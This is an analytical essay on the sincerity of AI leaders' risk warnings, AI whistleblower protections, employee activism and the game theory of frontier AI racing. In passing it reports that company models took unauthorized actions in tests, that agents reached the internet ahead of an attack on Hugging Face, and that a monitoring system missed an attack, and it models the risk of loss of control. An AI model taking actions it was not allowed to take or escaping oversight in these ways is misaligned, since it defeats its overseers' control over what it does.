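Some executives may believe the warnings while others exploit them. Doctorow (2026), in *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, reports the writer Cal Newport's view that AI leaders are truly terrified, as their words and actions over many years suggest. Doctorow does not dispute this, but says that believers share boardrooms with cynics who find the fear useful. That seems likely in any company with thousands of employees and outside investors. If so, knowing whether Amodei is sincere would not be enough to predict what Anthropic will do with his warnings.

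### Elon Musk and the argument from conduct

In March 2023, Elon Musk signed the six-month pause letter and registered his own AI company, xAI. This seems to discredit his call for a pause, since someone who really feared AI would presumably stop building it. Commentators still treat his signature as meaningful. *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), for example, recalls that "even Elon Musk" once wanted an industry-wide pause.

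Musk's new company, xAI, had no model to pause. Six months without progress at OpenAI would not have hurt xAI and would have helped it catch up, so Musk had good reason to sign whether or not he was sincere. If he was sincere, he might have founded xAI in the belief that he would build AI more safely than OpenAI would. Signing and founding xAI therefore don't show whether he meant what he signed. An offer to keep xAI from training anything until the industry had agreed on safety rules would have been better evidence. He also gave up nothing by saying "Dario is right" in September 2026, because he made no promise.

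Amodei has the opposite interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. A pause helps a company that is behind by holding back the leaders, but a freeze also helps the leaders by preserving their positions. Critics can find a selfish reason for almost any position an AI executive takes, so finding one is weak evidence that it is the executive's real reason.

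Karpf's newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei is "very concerned" about all this but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But three days earlier, Nolan had reported that OpenAI's listing was already slipping toward 2027, so Altman may have been giving a good reason for a delay that was going to happen anyway.

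### What insiders see and what they own

Insiders see models before their critics do. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a model on August 28 that was significantly more powerful than Astra, its strongest released model. Doctorow and Sacks could try Astra, but only OpenAI's staff could observe how the new model behaved.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees have usually seen more of the evidence, so we would expect this pattern if the evidence were worrying. But they also tend to own more stock, so someone who suspects self-interest would expect it too. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts partly avoids this problem because it polled machine learning researchers, few of whom can have owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.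 The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question specified a loss of human control.

Anthropic's listing shows how much money is at stake for insiders who own shares. On November 19, 2026, the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The price rose 17% that day, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. A hypothetical employee with 10,000 shares would have held $830,000 in stock at the offer price.

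That valuation is about 26 times the company's annualized third-quarter sales. Investors pay that much only when they expect sales to multiply, and those sales come from better models. A limit on frontier development threatens that growth. Anthropic would also still be committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute, some of which it had meant to use for training. On this reasoning, employees who ask for limits are arguing against their own financial interests.

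Doctorow's reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. If every company slows down, customers have less reason to switch and each company can spend less on the next model, so profits could rise even while growth falls. The result depends on the rule, since a limit that only Anthropic obeyed would hurt its shareholders badly, while one that froze the industry's current ranking might make them richer.

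Anthropic's share price is weak evidence either way. It fell below $83 within a week of the listing, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By December 4, four days after Amodei proposed legislation, it was about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Investors evidently did not think the proposals would ruin the company, but they may have expected the rules to help it or expected Congress to do nothing. Other news was also moving the price.

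### How much a signature is worth

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative if speaker and listener want the same thing, as when one driver waves another through a junction. A listener learns much less from it when the speaker would profit from being believed whether or not the statement is true. A costly signal is an act that requires too great a sacrifice for someone who did not mean it. Giving up a job at Anthropic is a smaller sacrifice for a researcher who thinks the work may kill people than for one who privately finds that idea silly, so resigning is some evidence that a researcher takes the danger seriously.

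Bayes' rule shows how far an insider's call for limits should move a reader. The reader multiplies the starting odds that a belief is true by how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that limits on frontier AI are needed, which gives odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Suppose also that an insider has a 60% chance of signing a statement calling for limits if they are needed and a 30% chance if they are not. The signature is twice as likely if limits are needed, so it doubles the odds to 0.86, a probability of 46%.

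| What the reader learns about one insider | Chance of it if limits are needed | Chance of it if they are not | Odds multiplied by | Belief moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, when signing took some conviction | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| Signed, when signing was easy | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Resigned in protest | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 81% |

Most insiders would not resign even if limits were badly needed. The resignation in the example is still strong evidence that limits are badly needed, because almost nobody would resign otherwise.

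A signature is weaker evidence of conviction when the signer's employer approves, because signing is easier. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July statement. The first twenty names on the *Pacing the Frontier* website include Amodei and four of Anthropic's other co-founders, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's leaders. Some may have felt awkward about not signing once their teammates had. Meta employees presumably felt pressure not to sign, since Zuckerberg published a very different vision on the day of the launch. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research there, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, signed anyway, so their signatures deserve more weight than most. Nearly a quarter of the signers at launch stayed anonymous. They risked little by signing that way, but their choice suggests they thought a public signature might be risky.

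Company headcounts show the same problem. By Andrew Trask's rough count, Anthropic's employees signed at about five times the rate of Google's, yet both companies build frontier models and nobody has shown that the evidence of danger is five times stronger at Anthropic. Much of the gap probably comes from whom each company hires, how the statement circulated and what managers thought of it. In the invented example, learning that an insider had considered signing and refused would lower the reader's belief from 30% to about 20%, but nobody knows how many of the non-signers refused.

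Adding up signatures is also risky because the signers influence one another. If each signature doubled the odds, ten independent ones would multiply them by 1,024 and raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 99.8%. If all ten signers had formed their opinion at the same internal briefing, their signatures would together count as one, and the estimate should rise only to 46%. The real signers fall between these two cases. Many read the same essays and test the same models, but they work for competing companies and each sees some results that the others do not.

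### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a long post on X around September 8, 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that he was worried about unsafe practices and about people underestimating what AI could do (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, MPR News, 2026). According to Nolan, he accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really grasped the stakes for civilization. He thought Anthropic's staff had grasped them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

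Researchers have been leaving AI companies, mostly OpenAI, with warnings like this for years. Nolan thought this case unusual because two senior people still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of the warning. "Jacob is correct here," wrote Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Marks, speaking only for himself, wrote that developers do believe their technology could cause extinction, and that researchers have no reliable way to align it, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further.

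Coxon's resignation should not raise a reader's estimate to 81%, because that figure applies to an insider the reader picked beforehand, and most people heard of Coxon only because he resigned. At the invented rates, about 28 of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees (0.5%) would resign in protest even if no limits were needed, and about 280 (5%) would if they were. A reader can't tell from one resignation whether limits are needed, although many resignations might show it. How much he gave up by resigning is also uncertain, because people who leave a company normally keep the shares they have already earned, and Anthropic was about to go public.

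Coxon's resignation counts against the advertising theory. He no longer had a job to protect, and he told the public that his former employer was behaving irresponsibly. His account of what Anthropic's staff believe matches what Hubinger and Marks wrote while still employed there. This is good evidence that the fear inside the company is sincere, though it could still be mistaken.

### "Why not quit?"

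Marks gave two reasons why companies keep building something they fear: commercial pressure and the worry that "less responsible" competitors would build it instead. Commercial pressure explains their conduct without excusing it, while the worry about competitors is meant as an excuse. That excuse is weak if every company can use it about the others, because they would then all race while believing they were justified. Coxon says something close to this happened at Anthropic.

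The excuse would be better if the company using it behaved so much more responsibly than its rivals that this outweighed the speed it adds to the race by competing. Some of this behavior is observable. After their models took unauthorized actions in tests, both Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated, and both were reportedly working on more powerful models. Those facts alone do not show a large difference between the two companies.

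Whether the excuse holds also depends on the person. If Hubinger left Anthropic, somebody less worried might take over alignment science there, so his staying could plausibly make the company's models safer. Coxon, by contrast, worked on training, where good work mostly brings stronger models sooner.

Leo Gao of OpenAI gave a more convincing reply in the comment he attached to the July statement. He wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so everyone has to slow down together. If other boats would only take his share, a fisherman can vote for catch limits and keep fishing until they pass without being a hypocrite. If Gao is right about the competition, continuing to build AI is therefore weak evidence about whether his fear is real. But anyone who says that only a common rule would help ought to accept it when it comes, even if their own company loses its lead.

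Executives at both companies have also given a different answer, that safety and capability do not really conflict. Stronger models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time, so building them could count as safety work. But as Nolan notes, a stronger model's failures can also do more damage. If a new model went wrong half as often but did ten times the harm each time, the expected harm would be five times greater. And if the executives believed this answer, they would have no reason to ask for a slowdown, yet Amodei and Altman both asked for one that same month.

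An insider may also think the gamble is worth taking. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is compatible with believing that things will probably turn out well, perhaps wonderfully, and someone who believes that can be sincerely afraid and still stay in the job. This defends the insider's sincerity, but it doesn't address the risk to everyone else, which Coxon objects to in the phrase "gambling with our lives."

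### Knowing the danger and knowing what to do about it

Working at an AI company makes people much better qualified to make some of these claims than to make others. In her comment on the July statement, Song wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software, and she named two tests that show it, CyberGym and ExploitGym. Other researchers can run those tests. Hubinger is in an excellent position to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. His job qualifies him much less to make his 10% estimate, because it concerns an event that has never happened, and nobody has a record of predicting such events correctly.

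Experience training models is much less help in deciding what governments should do. Christian Ryan, who works on Anthropic's technical staff, commented that he sees a US-supported effort as "existential" for "the liberties of the free world". Diplomats are better placed to judge whether other countries would trust an effort led from Washington, and antitrust lawyers to judge whether competitors may legally discuss a slowdown. Kahn finds a more useful precedent in the Cold War, when the United States regulated the manufacture and transport of nuclear material fairly strictly and still won. The same caution applies to Sacks, whose time in government gives him some basis for predicting that an AI agency would create long queues, but very little for judging how an unreleased model behaves when nobody is watching it.

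## How free are employees to speak, and do companies listen?

Outsiders usually learn how an unreleased model behaves only if someone inside the company tells them. An employee who does so without permission can lose their job and sometimes a large amount of money. Speaking as a group is safer, and staff at AI companies have occasionally forced their employers to change course that way, though they found it harder in 2026 than in 2018.

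### What keeps staff quiet

AI companies' confidentiality agreements cover much more than trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from confidential information, which is anything the company has not made public. The latter includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no commercial advantage. An engineer who told a reporter that a monitoring system had missed an attack might break such an agreement without helping any competitor.

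A non-disparagement clause forbids employees from criticizing the company, even using only public information. Employers usually ask for one when somebody leaves and offer something in return. At AI companies, that may be equity, which often makes up much of an employee's pay. While a company is private, its staff can generally sell shares only when it arranges or permits a sale, so it can punish critics by excluding them from sales. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 weakened that power over its own employees, because they can sell public shares without the company's help once any lock-up period ends.

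Foreign researchers have another reason to be careful. Someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Winning the job back in court two years later would be little help to a researcher who had already had to leave.

The law also used to offer very little protection to employees worried about future harm. Ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report lawbreaking, and building a model that nobody knows how to control may not be illegal.

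### The OpenAI exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which put at risk nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning equity he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the company backed down because of media coverage, and that the law would have given him little protection. Vox, which broke the story in May 2024, reported that people who signed could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. But such a threat can keep employees quiet even if the company never carries it out, and the secrecy kept them from learning whether it would.

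On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI. The four who were still there all signed anonymously, and the only current employee of any company to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The signers argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable. They made four requests of the companies:

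1. Do not use contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and do not punish it by withholding vested benefits.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

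The fourth is the hardest for an employer to accept. The person disclosing information would decide whether the other processes had failed, and nobody can take back a mistaken disclosure. The signers tried to meet this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

California later enacted parts of the first two requests. There has been much less progress on the third and fourth, which concern protection for employees who go public.

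### What the law protects

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | For reporting what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | All employees of frontier developers | Violations of law, including of SB 53 |
| | | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Also catastrophic dangers that break no law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Nobody specifically; the state's general labor law still applies | Under the general law, violations and substantial dangers to the public |
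| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Adopted | Workers, contractors, shareholders and some relatives | Breaches of EU law, including of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in Congress | Current and former AI employees | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any of their employees may report that the company made a false statement about catastrophic risk, failed to report a serious incident or ignored its own published safety framework. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this as the law's main success, because employees can now report a company for breaking promises that used to be voluntary.

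If a danger breaks no law, only "covered employees" may report it, and it is unclear who they are. LawAI thinks the term could include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The danger must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

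If a member of the OpenAI team that noticed agents reaching the internet in May 2026 had warned California's attorney general, SB 53 might not have protected them. Without a legal violation to point to, they would have needed to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the agents might kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars in damage. The warning would have been correct, but as far as anyone has reported, the July attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near either figure.

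Under SB 53, an employee can make a protected report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, also forbids contracts that would prevent such a report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must run an anonymous internal channel, update the reporting employee every month on their response, and brief the board every quarter. LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who had used the channel, and that SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying. The law also does not explicitly protect employees who go public, even when the danger is imminent.

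The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious deterrent, since the employee can win damages and a court order. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the firing, the company has to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, had a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor and legislators removed that section from the final version in March 2026. The removal did less harm than it might have, because New York's general whistleblower law already protects people who report a serious danger to the public, even if it threatens only one person. On this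 point, the general law protects engineers in New York better than California's AI law protects many engineers in San Francisco.

The 2019 EU directive protects a wider range of people. It can cover relatives who might suffer retaliation, which LawAI thinks would matter in the Bay Area because spouses there often both work in AI. A report must concern a breach of EU law, but neglecting a grave danger can be a breach because the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. Staff employed in California would probably get little protection from it, because each EU country applies it through its own national law.

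Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would let employees take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. It was still in its Senate committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, but Congress had still not passed it as of August.

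They prefer its standard, a "substantial and specific" danger, to California's casualty threshold. Federal law has used that wording for government employees for decades, and courts have not read it as requiring workers to wait for a catastrophe. Congress could also weaken existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years, and its final wording would determine whether SB 53's employee protections survived.

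### The October 2026 firings at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Korbak had been a point of contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI fired him over the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job.

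The other two gave different accounts. Balesni had been arranging a commitment among several companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes.

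OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details. A company that lets outsiders examine its models needs staff to follow rules about what those outsiders may see, and employers often have good reasons not to discuss individual cases in public. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the firings were ordinary discipline or retaliation without knowing which rules the three researchers allegedly broke.

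Koch (2026) emphasizes the timing of the firings in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. About two weeks later, the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The firings came two days after that. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral, but the dates are a matter of record.

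Whatever the truth about the three firings, their former colleagues now have to guess how much they can safely tell an evaluator. The researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Grassley's bill would not remove that fear even if it passed, because it covers reports to a supervisor, a government agency or Congress, and METR is a private organization.

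### When staff have changed what a company does

| Case | Demand | Signers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should leave a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage | Thousands | Google did not renew the contract |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The board should resign and bring back Altman | More than 700 of about 770 employees | Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left |
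| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 | Both companies signed Pentagon deals, and OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its own |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop pacing tools | 1,324 by August 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

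Google's management resisted the Maven protest at first, and several employees resigned before it gave in. Google then published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the pledge from its public website in February 2025, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

The OpenAI letter of November 2023 was the most successful of the four. After the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, nearly all the staff demanded his return and threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They risked little by leaving, because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, and their departure would have left OpenAI with almost nobody to build its models. The directors had the power to meet the demand immediately. Many employees also had a financial motive, because a planned share sale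 valued the company at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. Staff used the greatest leverage they have ever had over an AI company to restore its chief executive, against a board whose formal duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than its investors. Employees can therefore use their power to weaken oversight as well as to strengthen it.

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful purpose" as the only limit on military use of their models. Anthropic refused, and staff at its two biggest rivals, Google and OpenAI, published an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse as well. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on February 27, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that almost 400 of the first 450 signers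 worked at Google. The signers thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

OpenAI signed a deal anyway. Altman later apologized for it as "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Staff dissent and a customer boycott of ChatGPT both contributed to that. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the affair, Fortune (2026) reported. Nearly 600 Google employees signed a separate letter when news of Google's own deal leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand. Management told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, told Nolan that Google's terms require it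 to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, says the company learned from the employee protest against it. Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes organizing harder, and layoffs across the industry have made workers less secure. One Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had never heard of the Pentagon deal because management never clearly told them about it.

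Agreeing to the employees' demand had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could drop one contract and carry on much as before. By the time it accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing the same terms and told defense contractors to stop using its products. Google could reasonably expect similar treatment if it refused, and could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted all the companies to promise to refuse together, which might have made refusing less risky.

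Staff also lose leverage if their skills become less scarce. If AI agents take over more of the research, a mass resignation at OpenAI in 2028 might hurt the company much less than the one its staff threatened in 2023 would have.

The July 2026 statement is little evidence of whether companies listen to their employees, because management already agreed with it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already gone further in one respect, proposing that the government have legal authority to block the release of dangerous models. No employee had to persuade Amodei to sign. With their employers on their side, the signers had less to fear and more access to the White House, but they lost the usual means of pressing a demand. A walkout by OpenAI engineers would lose the company money and time but put very little pressure on the US government. It would also make OpenAI fall behind while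 its rivals carried on, which is the unilateral slowdown the signers say nobody can risk.

The signers can offer a government information and credibility. Both depend on their freedom to describe what they see, which exit agreements and weak whistleblower laws limit. Employees could also ask their own companies to take steps that need no one else's consent, such as publishing how fast internal research is accelerating or telling lobbyists not to oppose a particular bill. If Congress took up a limit that OpenAI or Google disliked, that company's staff could demand that it not oppose the limit. The company could meet that demand on its own, as Google could with its employees' demand in 2018.

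## Why do companies say they cannot slow down alone, and are they right?

A company that says it cannot slow down alone may mean that slowing down would hurt it too much, or that it would achieve too little. Anthropic made both claims in its June report. According to a summary published by Fudan University, it argued that a company that stopped while its competitors continued would fall behind them technically and commercially, and would do much less for safety than a joint pause would. The two claims need separate answers, because how much a slowdown would hurt the company doesn't determine how much good it would do.

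### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose there are only two companies, and each must either slow its research or race. The payoffs here are invented, and higher is better. If both slow down, each gets 3, because neither loses ground and the technology is safer. If both race, each gets 2, because they are still level but in more danger. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

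| Payoff to a company | If its rival paces | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 3 | 1 |
| It races | 4 | 2 |

If Anthropic paces, OpenAI gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If Anthropic races, OpenAI gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. OpenAI therefore does better by racing whatever Anthropic does. The same is true for Anthropic, so both companies race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the AI companies' situation in July. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reduces the dilemma to two conditions: each company does better by racing whatever the others do, and all of them would prefer universal restraint to universal racing. Adding companies often makes the dilemma worse, because each one keeps the whole gain from racing but bears a smaller share of the harm.

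Lowering one payoff, the lone racer's, to 2.5 changes the incentives. It might be that low because customers would return to the other company once it caught up, or because a system built in a hurry might ruin its maker too. OpenAI now does better by pacing if Anthropic paces, getting 3 instead of 2.5, but it still has to race if Anthropic races. Each company wants to do what the other does, which makes this an assurance game. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed arms races as both kinds of game, since some states would hold back if they expected others to.

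In an assurance game, a company races because it is not confident enough that its rival will pace. If *p* is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is better when *p* is above two thirds. An executive who says publicly that no company can slow down alone lowers everyone's estimate of *p*, which helps cause the race. In a prisoner's dilemma the same remark would do no harm, because the companies would race anyway.

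Which game the companies are in depends mostly on how much one company would gain by racing while the others slowed down. Nobody has measured that gain, but the companies' finances give some idea of what a company would lose by slowing down alone.

### What a company loses by falling behind

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows how soon customers respond when a company's models disappoint them. Its revenue still grew quickly, by 47% over the previous quarter, but it had grown by 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period of weaker model quality, saying that users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the two quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

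New models also arrive quickly. Mowshowitz's list of disappointments includes three versions of one model line, and by the end of August OpenAI was already training a model stronger than Astra. At that pace, a company that spends three extra months on safety may have to compete with its rivals' next model.

Researchers can leave for a company that is moving faster. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which showed how quickly this could happen. But researchers can also leave because a company is moving too fast, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. A company known for caution might find it easier to keep people like him.

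Investors have less power over Anthropic than one might expect at a company valued at more than a trillion dollars. As a public benefit corporation, it is required by Delaware law to balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shareholders who dislike a slowdown therefore cannot vote the managers out. They can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of employees' stock.

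The spending commitments are harder to escape. By November, Anthropic had promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with some payments running until 2045. Of this, $213.8 billion can be canceled or is owed only under certain conditions, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion, or ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also expects to make another $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments that the total doesn't include, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

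Anthropic can meet these bills only if its sales keep growing fast. But the contracts do not oblige it to use the chips for research, so it could train less and serve more customers, as long as customers still wanted its models. The commitments therefore become harder to meet if a company's models fall behind its rivals', which is a much greater risk when it slows alone than when all of them slow together. Anthropic also chose to sign the contracts. It had an ordinary business reason, since long-term capacity costs much less than the short-term compute that pushed it into an operating loss, but it has a weaker excuse for not slowing down than if someone else had imposed the commitments.

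By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own beyond letting in outside evaluators. Statements in a prospectus deserve more weight than a chief executive's essay, because investors can sue if they are misleading. But lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable threat, so the prospectus is better evidence that Anthropic fears falling behind than that falling behind would be fatal.

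### Li Gan's model of three racing companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, showed how the value of being first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines how much faster companies go because they are competing.

Gan imagines three companies going through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its own compute, which doubles every six months, among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%. The company chooses only the percentage for capability research, called its research share, and then keeps to it. With a research share of 50%, the takeoff takes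 18 months.

Cutting that share delays the company surprisingly little. Research speed in the model depends on the square root of the compute devoted to it, so half the compute gives 71% of the speed. The arrival time *T*, in months, for a research share of *x* percent comes from this formula:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The last bracket equals 1.83. For a share of 25%, the right side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59. Since 2^1.84 is also 3.59, *T* is 12 × 1.84, or 22.1 months. Halving the research share adds only four months, both because of the square root and because a slower company reaches each stage later, when it has more chips.

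A much longer delay requires an extreme cut in the research share. With a share of 0.06%, the right side comes to about 54 and the takeoff lasts 69 months. This is still less drastic than a total halt, because the company's compute keeps doubling. After 69 months, it is nearly 2,900 times as large as at the start, so 0.06% of it is more than all the compute the company began with.

The case for delay comes from what Gan calls the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophic failure or loss of control. Some of it comes from having a powerful model in use, and grows with every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. Companies that slow down therefore know more when they reach each stage, but spend longer exposed to the models they already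 have. If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan sets this probability at 75% for companies going at full speed. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which these companies cross in the last three months.

The commercial prize to be weighed against this danger is worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving early helps a company win it but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08, so a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

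The companies also ignore part of the risk they create. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three, but a company deciding how fast to go counts only its own loss, a third of their combined loss. Losses to the rest of humanity are left out, even from Gan's common rule, the single research share that would be best for the three companies jointly. On these assumptions, three companies that cared only about their combined fortunes would still slow the takeoff to 69 months if they could bind one another.

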